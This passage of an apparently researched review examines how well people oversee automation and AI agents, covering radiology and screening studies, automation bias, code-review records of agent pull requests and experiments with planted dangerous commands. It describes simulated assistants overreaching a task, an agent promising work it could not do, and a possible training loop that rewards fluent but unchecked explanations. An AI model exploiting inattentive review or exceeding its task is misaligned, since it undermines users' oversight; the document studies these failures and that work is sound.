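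The radiologists also raised fewer false alarms in the clinic, on 20% of the healthy cases compared with 27% in the laboratory, though that difference could be due to chance. In total, they flagged about 45 of the 100 images in the clinic and 57 or 58 in the laboratory. If the flags were corrections, the correction rate would have been about a fifth lower in the clinic, even though there were the same errors to find.

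The laboratory and the clinic differed in more than how rare cancers were. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful there, which would have weakened the result. The number of cancers was small, and the clinic figures treat 14 people as one reader. Still, poor images or a lack of ability can't easily explain why the clinic missed cancers that every reader later found.

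Airport screeners show the same pattern. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a study in which screeners examined five sets of bags. Guns, knives and bombs were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners found a larger share of them in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, where they were rare again. This is one argument for showing screeners planted images of weapons, as airports do.

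How often each kind of target appears seems to matter, as well as how often targets appear overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-search game. Players detected items that appeared more than 1% of the time in 92% of cases, but detected those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time in only 27%. If the same holds for AI oversight, reviewers who often catch an agent's common mistakes could still miss an unusual one. Rarity may not be the only cause of the gap, because some items may also have been harder to see.

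### Why people miss rare targets

Much of the evidence suggests that people can still recognise rare targets but become less willing to report them. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, summarise earlier studies in which people searching for rare targets stopped sooner and wanted stronger evidence before reporting one. Their sensitivity (how well they could tell a target from a harmless object) did not change.

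In their own first experiment, 60 people without medical training searched 500 mammograms, of which 20 contained a cancer. The researchers falsely told one group that they were missing around 40% of the cancers, when most people missed 20%. This group then missed fewer cancers than a group that got no feedback, but it also raised more false alarms and was no better at telling cancers from normal scans. A warning to be more careful may therefore raise the catch rate partly by making people more suspicious of everything. When people become less suspicious, they catch fewer real errors and make fewer false corrections, both of which lower the correction rate.

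Another explanation is that people stop thinking about the task. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the search. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity on missed targets. The measure depends on people reporting their own thoughts, and searching for letters online is duller than most professional work.

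Kunar and colleagues cite research suggesting that the decline in attention seen in laboratory studies may not occur in clinical mammography, where readers have strong reasons to care about what they find. Bainbridge's half-hour limit therefore may not apply to every job. But motivation does not remove the whole problem, since the radiologists in the study by Evans and colleagues believed they were reading real patients' scans. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes the low-prevalence effect as stubborn and notes that drivers, too, are less likely to notice hazards when hazards are rare.

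### Wrong suggestions from a trusted machine

The search experiments gave people an image without advice, but a person reviewing an AI system's work usually starts with the system's answer, which can influence what they see. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion even when it is wrong. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors around 55% of the time when the automation was wrong or silent, even though they had the information to catch the problem.

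*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a rating that supposedly came from an AI system, then gave their own rating on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggested ratings were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating in almost 80% of cases when the suggestion was right and in less than 20% when it was wrong, according to Inside Precision Medicine. Physician's Weekly reports figures of 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

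A radiologist who gave the right rating despite a wrong suggestion had in effect corrected the machine. Given the same wrong suggestions, the least experienced group would therefore have made fewer than half as many successful corrections as the most experienced. The rarity of wrong suggestions is unlikely to explain so many misses, because nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong. However, the drop from about 80% overstates how much the wrong suggestions lowered accuracy, because the correct suggestions had probably raised the radiologists' scores above what they could have managed alone.

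Another study recorded where readers looked. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when an AI system failed to flag a cancer, the typical reader found 39% of cancers, down from 71%. Readers also fixed their eyes on the images less often and for less time. This direct measure of attention is better evidence of inattention than the misses alone.

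### Skill after practice disappears

All these experiments measured people over minutes, hours or single readings, which is too short to show whether they lose skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) comes closer. It followed Polish doctors at four centres that introduced software to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. The study compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

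The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. That share fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

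This was an observational study, so something other than the software may have caused the drop. It had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, and the patients or the centres' working conditions could have changed in ways that the adjustment missed. Critics pointed to workload in particular. The centres carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those done with the software, which was nearly twice as many as in the first. More hurried doctors might have found fewer adenomas even if their skills had not declined.

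Nobody examined the patients a second time, so the number of misses is unknown, as it is with a correction log. Part of the fall could in principle have occurred because the patients had fewer adenomas to find.

Three months also seems a short time for such experienced doctors to lose much knowledge. They may instead have lost a habit, such as scanning the whole picture without waiting for the software to highlight something. Such a habit would probably be easier to recover than expertise, but the detection rate does not show which they lost. The study also did not measure how well the doctors could catch the software's mistakes. It gives some support to Bainbridge's claim that people lose abilities they hand over to a machine, but showing how much they lose would require a controlled study with a longer follow-up.

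### Machines that are hard to follow

These studies are not evidence about legibility, since the tumours and banned items were as visible as ever. People caught fewer of them because of how they searched or what they expected. A better source of evidence about machines that are hard to follow is aviation, where pilots lost track of what the autopilot was doing.

An aircraft's autopilot has many modes, such as holding an altitude or descending at a set rate. The same setting can have different effects in different modes, and the system can change mode without the pilot directly commanding it. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), Nadine Sarter and David Woods described how pilots could misjudge which mode was active and be surprised by what the aircraft did next. Their evidence included pilots' reports and a simulator study of 20 experienced airline pilots. Most of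 the difficulties in that study came from pilots losing track of the mode or not fully understanding how the modes worked together.

An Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. One likely explanation is that the crew meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode in which their entry meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The display showed which mode was active, but the visible difference between the two modes was small and easy to overlook.

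Mode confusion differs from complacency because a fully alert pilot can still experience it. Skill also matters, because a pilot who knew the system better would need fewer cues from the display. The work on autopilots shows that a machine can act correctly by its own rules while its supervisor misunderstands it. It does not report that pilots caught a smaller share of errors as autopilots became less legible.

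An obvious remedy is to show people more of how the system works. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested this in experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model. Some could see how the model weighed each feature, while others saw only the features and the model's predicted price. The model used either two features or eight, but its predictions were the same in every version.

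People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, such as a far too high price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information overloaded people and drew their attention away from the odd apartment.

The transparent model was easier to understand in one sense, but it was less legible to people trying to catch large errors. If a company revealed more of an agent's reasoning and corrections then fell, it could not assume that people had understood the work and found nothing wrong. The participants were not experts, and a price formula is far simpler than an agent's log, so the effect could be larger or smaller in practice. Neither this study nor the work on autopilots tracked whether a system became harder to judge as it improved.

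### Is it wrong to check a reliable machine less often?

The word "complacency" implies that the person did something wrong. In a 2000 paper, the engineering psychologists Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that the term blames operators for missing signals when the cause may be poor system design (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*). They also argued that a missed failure does not show that the operator was checking too little.

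An operator with several things to watch has to divide their attention, and looking often at an instrument that almost never changes would take time from others that need it more. Suppose the best strategy is to look at a reliable machine once every ten minutes, and a failure stays visible for one minute. Even an operator who does this perfectly will miss about nine failures in ten. To show complacency, a researcher would therefore have to show that the operator looked less often than the best strategy required. According to the aviation-safety site SKYbrary, that strategy is very difficult to define rigorously. Detection also depends on how clear the signal is and how much evidence the operator wants before acting.

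*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* modeled the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation where one task was automated, then compared this with data on what people had done. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. People using automation with constant, high reliability monitored it less efficiently than they could have, but they became more efficient over time, which does not fit the idea that they had grown complacent.

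The objection weakens any claim that people who catch few failures have become careless. Participants in the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues had two other tasks, and it may have been sensible to give those more attention. Evans and colleagues found that radiologists missed more cancers when cancers were rare, but they think that being slow to report rare events is usually a good response. In Lijo's model, a reviewer likewise rationally spends less time on a more accurate AI system.

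But the objection is about whether to blame the operator, and the failures go unnoticed either way. An operator who looks once every ten minutes reports one failure in ten, whether looking that rarely is rational or careless.

Rational checking also depends, as in Lijo's model, on knowing how often the machine fails. An operator who learns this only from the failures they notice will underestimate it. If a machine fails in 10% of cases and its operator catches half of those failures, they will see a failure rate of 5%. Given what they have seen, they may reasonably decide to check less. They will then catch even fewer failures and may reasonably conclude that the machine has improved.

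Some of the evidence does not depend on how often people look. Radiologists in the mammography studies had to give a verdict on every image, so they could spend less time on the ones that contained errors but could not skip them. Following a usually reliable suggestion might be sensible for someone who is less accurate than the machine, but it is harder to defend when the person's job is to catch the machine's mistakes.

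### From cockpits to AI agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this literature to AI agents. They argue that supervising agents erodes the attention, judgement and skill that supervision needs, and that current products make the problem worse. Their position paper reviews other people's research and reports no new data.

Parts of the comparison are convincing. People often approve an agent's actions while trying to do their own work, which resembles the divided attention in the flight simulation. The agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than most people can read them, as Bainbridge warned a computer might. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, shortcuts that could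 lead people to miss errors.

There is less evidence of a lasting decline in people who supervise agents. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on developers' accounts of boredom and lost concentration, and on early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI model. Those findings may be a reason for concern, but writing an essay with AI is a different task from checking an agent. None of these findings shows the same overseers catching a smaller share of comparable errors after months of supervising agents.

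Mitchell and colleagues also answer an objection critics might raise, that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person is expected to authorise as they happen. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to learn their weaknesses. Adaptation may be harder for these reasons, but researchers would still have to measure how far people adapt.

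Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking how often people disagree with an agent. They suggest that if disagreement declines over time, or as the work gets more complex, the cause may be growing acquiescence rather than a better agent. A better agent could also explain a decline over time, but a decline on more complex work is more suspicious because harder tasks would normally bring more errors. They also suggest checking whether review time fails to rise with complexity, and whether people stop asking for more information when the stakes are high. These are better indicators of attention than the correction rate. They recommend planted errors and audits as well, but warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without checking any better.

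Their most far-reaching claim is that weak oversight could feed back into training. A tired overseer approves a plan because its explanation sounds fluent. The developer treats the approval as a sign of success and uses it to train the next version of the agent. Training then favours confident summaries and simplified plans that people approve without much thought, which makes careful oversight even harder. This could happen without anyone intending it, whenever approval is easier to obtain than correct work.

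If this happened, human inattention would make an agent less legible, and corrections could keep falling from one version to the next. Mitchell and colleagues describe this loop as a possibility and do not test it. It would matter only if careless approvals outweighed other evidence in the training signal, such as whether the code runs. Mitchell and colleagues also note that developers are moving towards feedback from AI systems, and they see this as a further reason not to rely on human feedback to correct mistakes. That shift could weaken the loop by giving human approvals less influence, unless the AI graders have learned to reward the same fluent explanations.

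## What do the records of code review show about agents' work, and what can they not show?

Open-source software projects publish their reviews of each proposed code change, including the changes that AI agents write. Researchers can therefore compare how people treat agents' work with how they treat each other's across hundreds of projects.

A reviewer can read a pull request's description and changed lines, and run the code or its tests. The reviewer can then ask questions, request changes, edit the code, approve the request or close it. If someone with authority over the project merges the request, the code becomes part of the project, and others may later edit or delete it. The record includes comments, approvals, edits and the final decision, but it doesn't show how much of the code the reviewer read. An approval without comments looks the same whether the reviewer studied the code for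 an hour or didn't read it.

Reviewers often seem to approve code without comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) analysed merged pull requests from 224 organisations with notable AI projects. Among requests with no detectable AI use, about 80% had a formal review by someone other than the author, in early 2024 and again in the first half of 2026. But people commented on specific lines in only 20–26% of requests, even excluding accounts that submit requests in bulk. Most reviews therefore included no comments on specific lines, though some may have included a general remark.

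Although the review rate held steady, human comments per thousand changed lines had fallen by June 2026 to 46% of their early-2024 level in requests with no detectable AI use, and to 36% in requests with detectable use. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor nearly tripled the amount of code they submitted. Writing the same number of comments on three times as much code would reduce comments per line by two thirds, so reviewers may have spread the same effort over more code. The code may also have needed fewer comments. Bodkin and colleagues say the decline suggests reduced attention, but they don't treat such measures as proof that people understand the code less well.

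### Who reviews agents' pull requests?

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined the review records of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular GitHub projects. They found no recorded review for 61%. Another 23% had comments only from AI reviewers, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

These figures include no human comparison, so Duma and colleagues also compared agents' and people's requests within the same projects. In those projects, 29% of agents' requests had no recorded review, compared with 35% of people's. The table gives each outcome as a share of all requests in those projects.

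| Recorded review | Agent-written requests | Human-written requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 35% |
| AI reviewers only | 41% | 35% |
| People and AI reviewers | 24% | 14% |
| People only | 6% | 17% |

The 61% and 29% figures differ because they cover different projects. Only 9,616 of the agent-written requests came from projects for which the researchers also had human-written ones. In the other projects, 74% of agents' requests had no recorded review. Those projects may have fewer reviewers, in which case human-written requests would often go unreviewed there too. The overall 61% is therefore weak evidence that people check agents' work less *because* an agent wrote it.

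Bodkin and colleagues saw a similar effect. The review rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for requests with signs of AI use than for others, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. Part of the apparent difference between AI-written and human-written code came from who submitted it.

The matched comparison does show a difference in who did the reviewing. Among requests with any review, people alone reviewed 8% of the agent-written ones and 25% of the human-written ones. Reviews by both people and AI made up for most of that difference, so people took part in reviewing about 30% of requests of either kind. A smaller share of agent-written requests went unreviewed because AI reviewers commented on more of them.

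About 26% of people's comments on agent-written requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with 2% of their comments on human-written requests. Excluding these instructions and commands to other automated tools, people wrote about 0.43 comments per agent-written request and 0.74 per human-written one. This difference does not establish that people corrected agents less, because the count excludes instructions to fix something, which are corrections, and includes thanks and "LGTM" ("looks good to me"). Duma and colleagues also did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

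The researchers counted every request without comments as unreviewed because they had no way to identify silent approvals. This overstates how much work went unread. But they also counted a person who typed "LGTM" after a glance as a reviewer. The figures don't separate merged requests from those that were closed or ignored, so the 61% counted as unreviewed does not mean that projects accepted all of that work without review.

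### Longer conversations about agents' code

In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied 278,790 review conversations attached to specific blocks of code in 300 GitHub projects. They found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on agent-written code than on human-written code, which seems at first to contradict the idea that people scrutinise agents less.

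Conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, so the difference is about a fifth of a comment per conversation. The count includes the agent's own replies, which appeared in about two thirds of conversations about agent-written code, so it can rise without the reviewer examining the code more closely. In one 16-comment exchange, an agent offered to move some changes into a separate pull request, but when the reviewer asked where it was, the agent replied that it could not create one.

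The study also includes only conversations in which a reviewer had commented. People might comment on fewer agent-written requests but have longer exchanges when they do, which would fit both this result and the matched comparison by Duma and colleagues. The sample also had far fewer conversations in which people reviewed agents' code (6,519) than conversations in which they reviewed other people's (116,874).

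In the study, about half of the conversations that finished after the first round of human review led to a related change to the code, whether a human or an agent had written it. Across all conversations, including unfinished ones, the share was 47.6% for human-written code and 17.5% for agent-written code. The figure for agents is lower mostly because only about a third of the conversations about their code had finished at that stage, compared with nearly all of those about human-written code.

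The questions reviewers asked may be better evidence about legibility. Questions about the purpose or design of the code made up 31% of reviewers' opening comments on human-written code, but 17% of those on agent-written code. Agents may have explained their changes better, or reviewers may have doubted that an agent could answer usefully. Reviewers may also have been making less effort to understand the code. Zhong and colleagues did not measure what the reviewers understood.

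AI reviewers do not clearly make up for a lack of human reviewers. When an AI reviewer commented first, 85–87% of conversations ended without a reply. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI reviewers suggested, compared with 56.5% of those that people suggested. The low adoption rate could mean the suggestions were poor or developers ignored good ones. Either way, a recorded AI review is not evidence that a person considered the problem it raised.

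### What reviewers report about their own standards

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 software practitioners matched questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. About 61% said they require more evidence before approving AI-written ones. If doubts remained at the end of a review, 43.9% would block an AI-written request, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

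These answers describe what people believe they do, which may differ from what they do when they have a long queue of requests. But the answers could also be accurate and still fit the records, because respondents reported putting more weight on running AI-written code on their own machines and inspecting its tests, and neither check has to be recorded on GitHub.

Some pull requests may also go unreviewed because reviewers find them too hard to assess. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners were more likely to defer or reject AI-written requests that lacked a clear purpose, evidence of testing or someone responsible for them. A reviewer who puts such a request aside leaves no comments on it. Poor legibility could therefore lower the number of recorded corrections without anyone approving bad code.

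### Merges and rejections

Whether a project merged a pull request is an even cruder measure. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read the records of 717 agent-written pull requests by hand. Of the merged requests, 79% showed neither a revision in response to feedback nor an edit by the reviewer, 15% showed one of these corrections, and the records of the rest were unclear.

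Reviewers visibly corrected 29 of the 49 merged requests from GitHub's Copilot, but only one of the 167 from OpenAI's Codex. According to *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), a developer using Codex reviews the result before opening a pull request, whereas Copilot opens the request itself. Codex's work may therefore have been corrected before the public record began, so the low count is weak evidence that it made almost no mistakes. Peralta and colleagues also suggest that the projects using each agent had different review habits.

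Rejections are also hard to interpret. Only 36% of the rejected requests showed a clear failure by the agent, such as a failed test or a reviewer's comment that the change did not work. Another 31% were rejected for other reasons, such as being replaced by another request, and 33% had no visible reason. Counting every rejection as an error would make the agents look worse than the evidence justifies, and some of these rejections may have been false corrections.

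### Six projects before and after AI tools

*Examining Software Engineering Practices in the Pre-AI and Post-AI Era*, by Ebiwonjumi, Ahakonye and Kim, compares 57,896 merged pull requests from 2018–2021 and 2022–2025 across six large projects, including the data-analysis library pandas and the web framework Django. Between the two periods, review comments fell from 3.12 to 2.47 per request, and the share of requests with no comments rose from 63% to 69%. The share of code changes labelled as bug fixes rose from 35.8% to 38.0%.

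If reviewers were missing more errors, we would expect fewer comments and more bug fixes. Ebiwonjumi and colleagues suggest that reviewers may have become overconfident in AI-assisted code, but they did not measure which requests involved AI. The projects also matured over the eight years, and their contributors changed. The average request touched 7.8 files in the later period, down from 19.5, although it changed slightly more lines. More focused requests may need less discussion.

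Bug fixes did not become more common in every project either. Their share rose sharply in pandas and React and slightly in Django, but fell in scikit-learn, Node.js and TensorFlow. The researchers identified bug fixes by searching for words such as "fix" and "issue", so the result would change if developers described their work differently. Developers can also fix more bugs because they have become better at finding them. The study shows that comments became rarer in these projects, but gives little reason to blame AI for the change in bug fixes.

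### Later edits as a second kind of correction

If reviewers miss an error, someone may still fix it after the merge, so later edits can reveal mistakes that the review record left out. An industry report had raised the concern that developers soon revise or delete AI-assisted code, so Rahman, Begoug and Shihab tested whether this was true of agents' code.

The study followed 648,959 lines that agents and people had added to 215 projects, until someone changed each line or 2025 ended. The main result was a hazard ratio of 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93). Among lines not yet changed, an agent's line was about 17% less likely to be changed at any given time than a person's line in the same project. By the end, developers had changed 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the people's.

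In the first two weeks after merging, developers changed agent-written and human-written lines at about the same rate, and the difference was largest after 90 days. The difference came mainly from Copilot and Codex. Code from Devin, an agent marketed as working more independently, changed at about the same rate as human code. The study covered only merged requests, so it describes code that had already passed whatever review it received.

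The result also depended on how the researchers weighted the data. A few very large pull requests contained a large share of the lines, so the main analysis gave every pull request equal weight. When the researchers gave every line equal weight instead, the hazard ratio was 0.91 and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

In November 2026 the same team published a reanalysis, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, that tried 88 combinations of reasonable analytical choices. In a comparison across all the projects, the hazard ratio for Devin's code was 0.90 when every line counted equally, 1.19 when every request did, and 1.56 when every block of consecutive lines did. Depending on the weighting, the same code appeared to be longer-lived than human code or much shorter-lived, though only the last of these estimates was statistically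 significant.

Most of the disagreement came from one pull request, which contained 42% of Devin's lines. Developers had changed fewer than 5% of the lines in that pull request. Removing it raised the line-by-line ratio from 0.90 to 1.42, although neither estimate was precise enough to rule out a ratio of 1, which would mean no difference.

The results also depended on which files the researchers included. Some projects store copies of other people's libraries, or files generated by a program. Regenerating such a file changes thousands of lines at once, even though nobody has found an error in them. With these files included, 46.5% of the human-written lines changed, compared with 25.0% without them. Most of the extra lines came from a single file. Including these files would have made agents' code seem to last far longer than people's, with a ratio of about 0.4 instead of 0.9.

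For Copilot and the other agents that developers supervise more closely, the estimate stayed below 1 under nearly every choice but was often too uncertain to establish a difference. Lines in the same project tend to change together, so hundreds of thousands of them provide much less evidence than the same number of independent lines would. Treating Devin's lines as independent made the margin of error about 50 times too small.

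It is also hard to decide what counts as a change. About 19% of edits to the content of a line altered only spaces or other blank characters. In one project, a single commit restyled 128 of Devin's lines to pass an automatic style check. The researchers therefore tried a stricter definition that excluded changes to names, values and formatting. By this definition, code from the supervised agents did last longer than human code in the same projects, with a ratio of 0.72. But the definition also excludes corrections to wrong numbers, which may be the kind of error that matters.

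Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for fixes directly and found, as Rahman and colleagues report, that 3.68% of agents' pull requests were followed within 30 days by another to fix a problem, compared with 2.34% of people's. Counting these fixes comes closer to counting missed errors than counting all edits does, and by this measure the agents did worse. About 70% of those fixes came from the same agent that wrote the code, so a count of human corrections would leave many of them out. Rahman and colleagues re-ran this design and four others on their own data, and each result changed when they altered a single choice.

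### Why code survives unchanged

Even a perfectly measured survival rate would be hard to interpret. A line of code may survive because it is correct, because nobody uses it, or because its faults have not surfaced yet. It may also be so hard to follow that developers avoid changing it, in which case poor legibility would reduce later corrections just as it can reduce corrections during review.

The data can partly test whether agents' code is just in files that change less often. Adjusting for each file's age, its recent activity and whether it contained tests moved the hazard ratio from 0.83 to 0.88, so these factors explained about a quarter of the difference. Test code changes less often than other code, and 36% of the supervised agents' lines were in test files, compared with 24% of people's.

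If agents' code survived only because its defects took longer to appear, bug fixes should make up a larger share of its later edits. They made up 35.6% of the commits that changed agents' code and 32.5% of those that changed human code, a difference too small to be a clear sign of delayed defects. But the researchers identified bug fixes from keywords in developers' messages, and in their reanalysis keyword rules agreed poorly with human judgement. The observation period also ended after five to twelve months, so the data would miss faults that took longer to appear.

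None of these records can show whether code is unused or whether people are afraid to change it. Researchers would also need to know how often the code runs and whether developers have worked around it. In the survey by Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 29.3% of respondents said unclear ownership would make them pause a review of AI-written code, compared with 14.6% for human-written code. This only hints that developers may be reluctant to change AI-written code, because pausing a review is different from avoiding code that a project has already accepted.

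### What the records support

A team whose correction rate has fallen can check its review records to see whether reviewing has also changed, for instance because AI reviewers now do work that people used to do. Reviewing may have changed even if the share of requests reviewed has stayed constant, since reviewers may be writing far fewer comments per line.

The public records do not establish that people have stopped catching agents' errors. Within the same projects, people took part in reviewing agents' pull requests about as often as human-written ones, and most analyses did not find that agents' merged code was changed sooner than human-written code. The records also do not justify treating fewer corrections as evidence of fewer errors. Confirmed bug fixes give a minimum for the number of errors that reviewers missed, but the records give no maximum, so estimating the catch rate requires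 other evidence, such as experiments with known defects.

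## How often do people catch known errors in an agent's work?

Researchers can measure the catch rate directly when they know where the errors are, usually because they planted them. In recent experiments with AI agents and similar tools, people caught about 14% to 66% of the known errors overall. The lowest figure comes from a test in which almost every prompt was harmless.

### One dangerous command among many safe ones

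For Anthropic's test of permission prompts, a research vendor paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not that it was interested in their approvals. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

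Only 13.6% of the testers refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which suggests that attention faded, since people don't lose the ability to recognise a dangerous command within one session. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Unless the timing of the command was randomised, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quick to approve from the start.

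Some testers may also have lacked the skill to see the danger. Anthropic's article describes them as professional testers, while its chart caption calls them paid developers. An online game gives some idea of which threats people can recognise when they are looking for them. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions by players who approved or denied an agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player missed a third of them. But players missed only 11.7% of the openly destructive ones, such as a command to delete every file on the computer.

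Anthropic's testers approved 86% of commands that the company considered clearly dangerous. The players knew that threats were coming, and people who seek out such a game probably know more about commands than most. Even so, the size of the gap suggests that the testers missed more commands through inattention than because the commands were illegible.

Anthropic published the test when it was making auto mode the default in place of permission prompts, so it had a commercial reason to show that prompts work badly. The testers also had none of their own code or data at risk, which may have made them less careful than developers on a real project, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The 13.6% figure is therefore good evidence that people can approve obvious dangers, but a poor estimate of how often working developers do.

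Claude Code's real users approve 97% of permission prompts and reject 3%. That rejection rate is almost useless for measuring how well they catch dangerous commands. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and users reject 3% of the others. If the share of dangerous commands they caught fell from 17% to 5%, their total rejections would fall from about 30.1 to about 30.0 per 1,000 prompts.

The rejection rate has fallen too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) gave the approval rate as 93% in March, so the rejection rate fell from 7% then to 3% by the August announcement. The agent may have proposed better commands, or users may have read them less carefully. The mix of prompts probably changed as well. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost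 any command. The share of users with such a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

A low rejection rate may be more informative when it can be compared with the rates of other people using the same tool. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026) tested students who used an AI tool that suggests code as they type. Some of the suggestions were attention checks that a careful student should have rejected. Students who accepted more suggestions tended to fail more of these checks (a correlation of 0.73). Part of this correlation is automatic, because a student who accepts everything also accepts every attention check. Still, the students who corrected the tool least were mostly the ones who missed the most bad suggestions.

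### Why do people reject plans more often than commands?

Claude Code sometimes presents a plan for the user to approve before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex.

Another possibility is that plans are more legible. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, while a permission prompt shows a command whose effects may be hard to work out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents' handling of files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a command that runs a setup script looks routine, but the user can't see what the script will do. More often, in 80 reports, the user had let all actions run without approval, whether through inattention or by choice.

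People may also save their attention for the decisions they consider important. A plan arrives once, at a natural pause, while permission prompts can interrupt a developer dozens or hundreds of times a day. In a survey of developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. These developers were apparently able and willing to check the agent, but they focused on its code. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action.

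Preference could explain why people reject plans more often than commands, even if they catch errors equally well in both. A user may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach or have thought of a new requirement. A single command is usually a small step towards something the user has already agreed to, so they have less reason to object. Nobody knows how many of the rejected plans or approved commands contained errors, so the two percentages don't measure how often people catch errors. A fair test would show similar people the same errors in plans and in commands.

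### The same errors under three permission systems

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who did not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, each described in plain language. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a pass to an airport lounge.

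People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions. They did far better than Anthropic's testers, and the plain language may have helped. But seven of the 18 actions were overreach, and the session had fewer than 50 prompts, so the comparison can't separate the effect of legibility from the effects of rarity and fatigue.

People's preferences clearly affected what they approved. Among those asked to approve each action individually, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Neither action was part of the task. People seem to have judged whether they would mind an action as well as whether they had asked for it, so they may not have considered some of the overreach they approved a mistake.

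Yan also tested two ways of reducing the number of prompts. The assistant attempted the same 18 actions in every group. In one group, an AI model had screened the actions in advance and passed ten to the person, including all seven that went too far. In the other, people first wrote rules for whether the assistant should go ahead, ask, or never act when it came to spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The table shows the average outcomes per person for the seven actions that went too far.

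| Permission system | Prompts of all kinds | Overreach the person refused | Overreach a rule blocked | Overreach carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 18 | 4.2 | – | 2.8 |
| AI model screens actions first | 10 | 3.8 | – | 3.2 |
| Person writes rules first | 10.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.2 |

People who wrote rules refused less than half as much overreach as people who approved every action, yet the assistant carried out 50% more overreach in the rule-writing group. A manager who saw only the refusals might conclude that the assistant had started to behave better, although it behaved identically in both groups. Automatic blocks can account for at most about two fifths of the drop in refusals.

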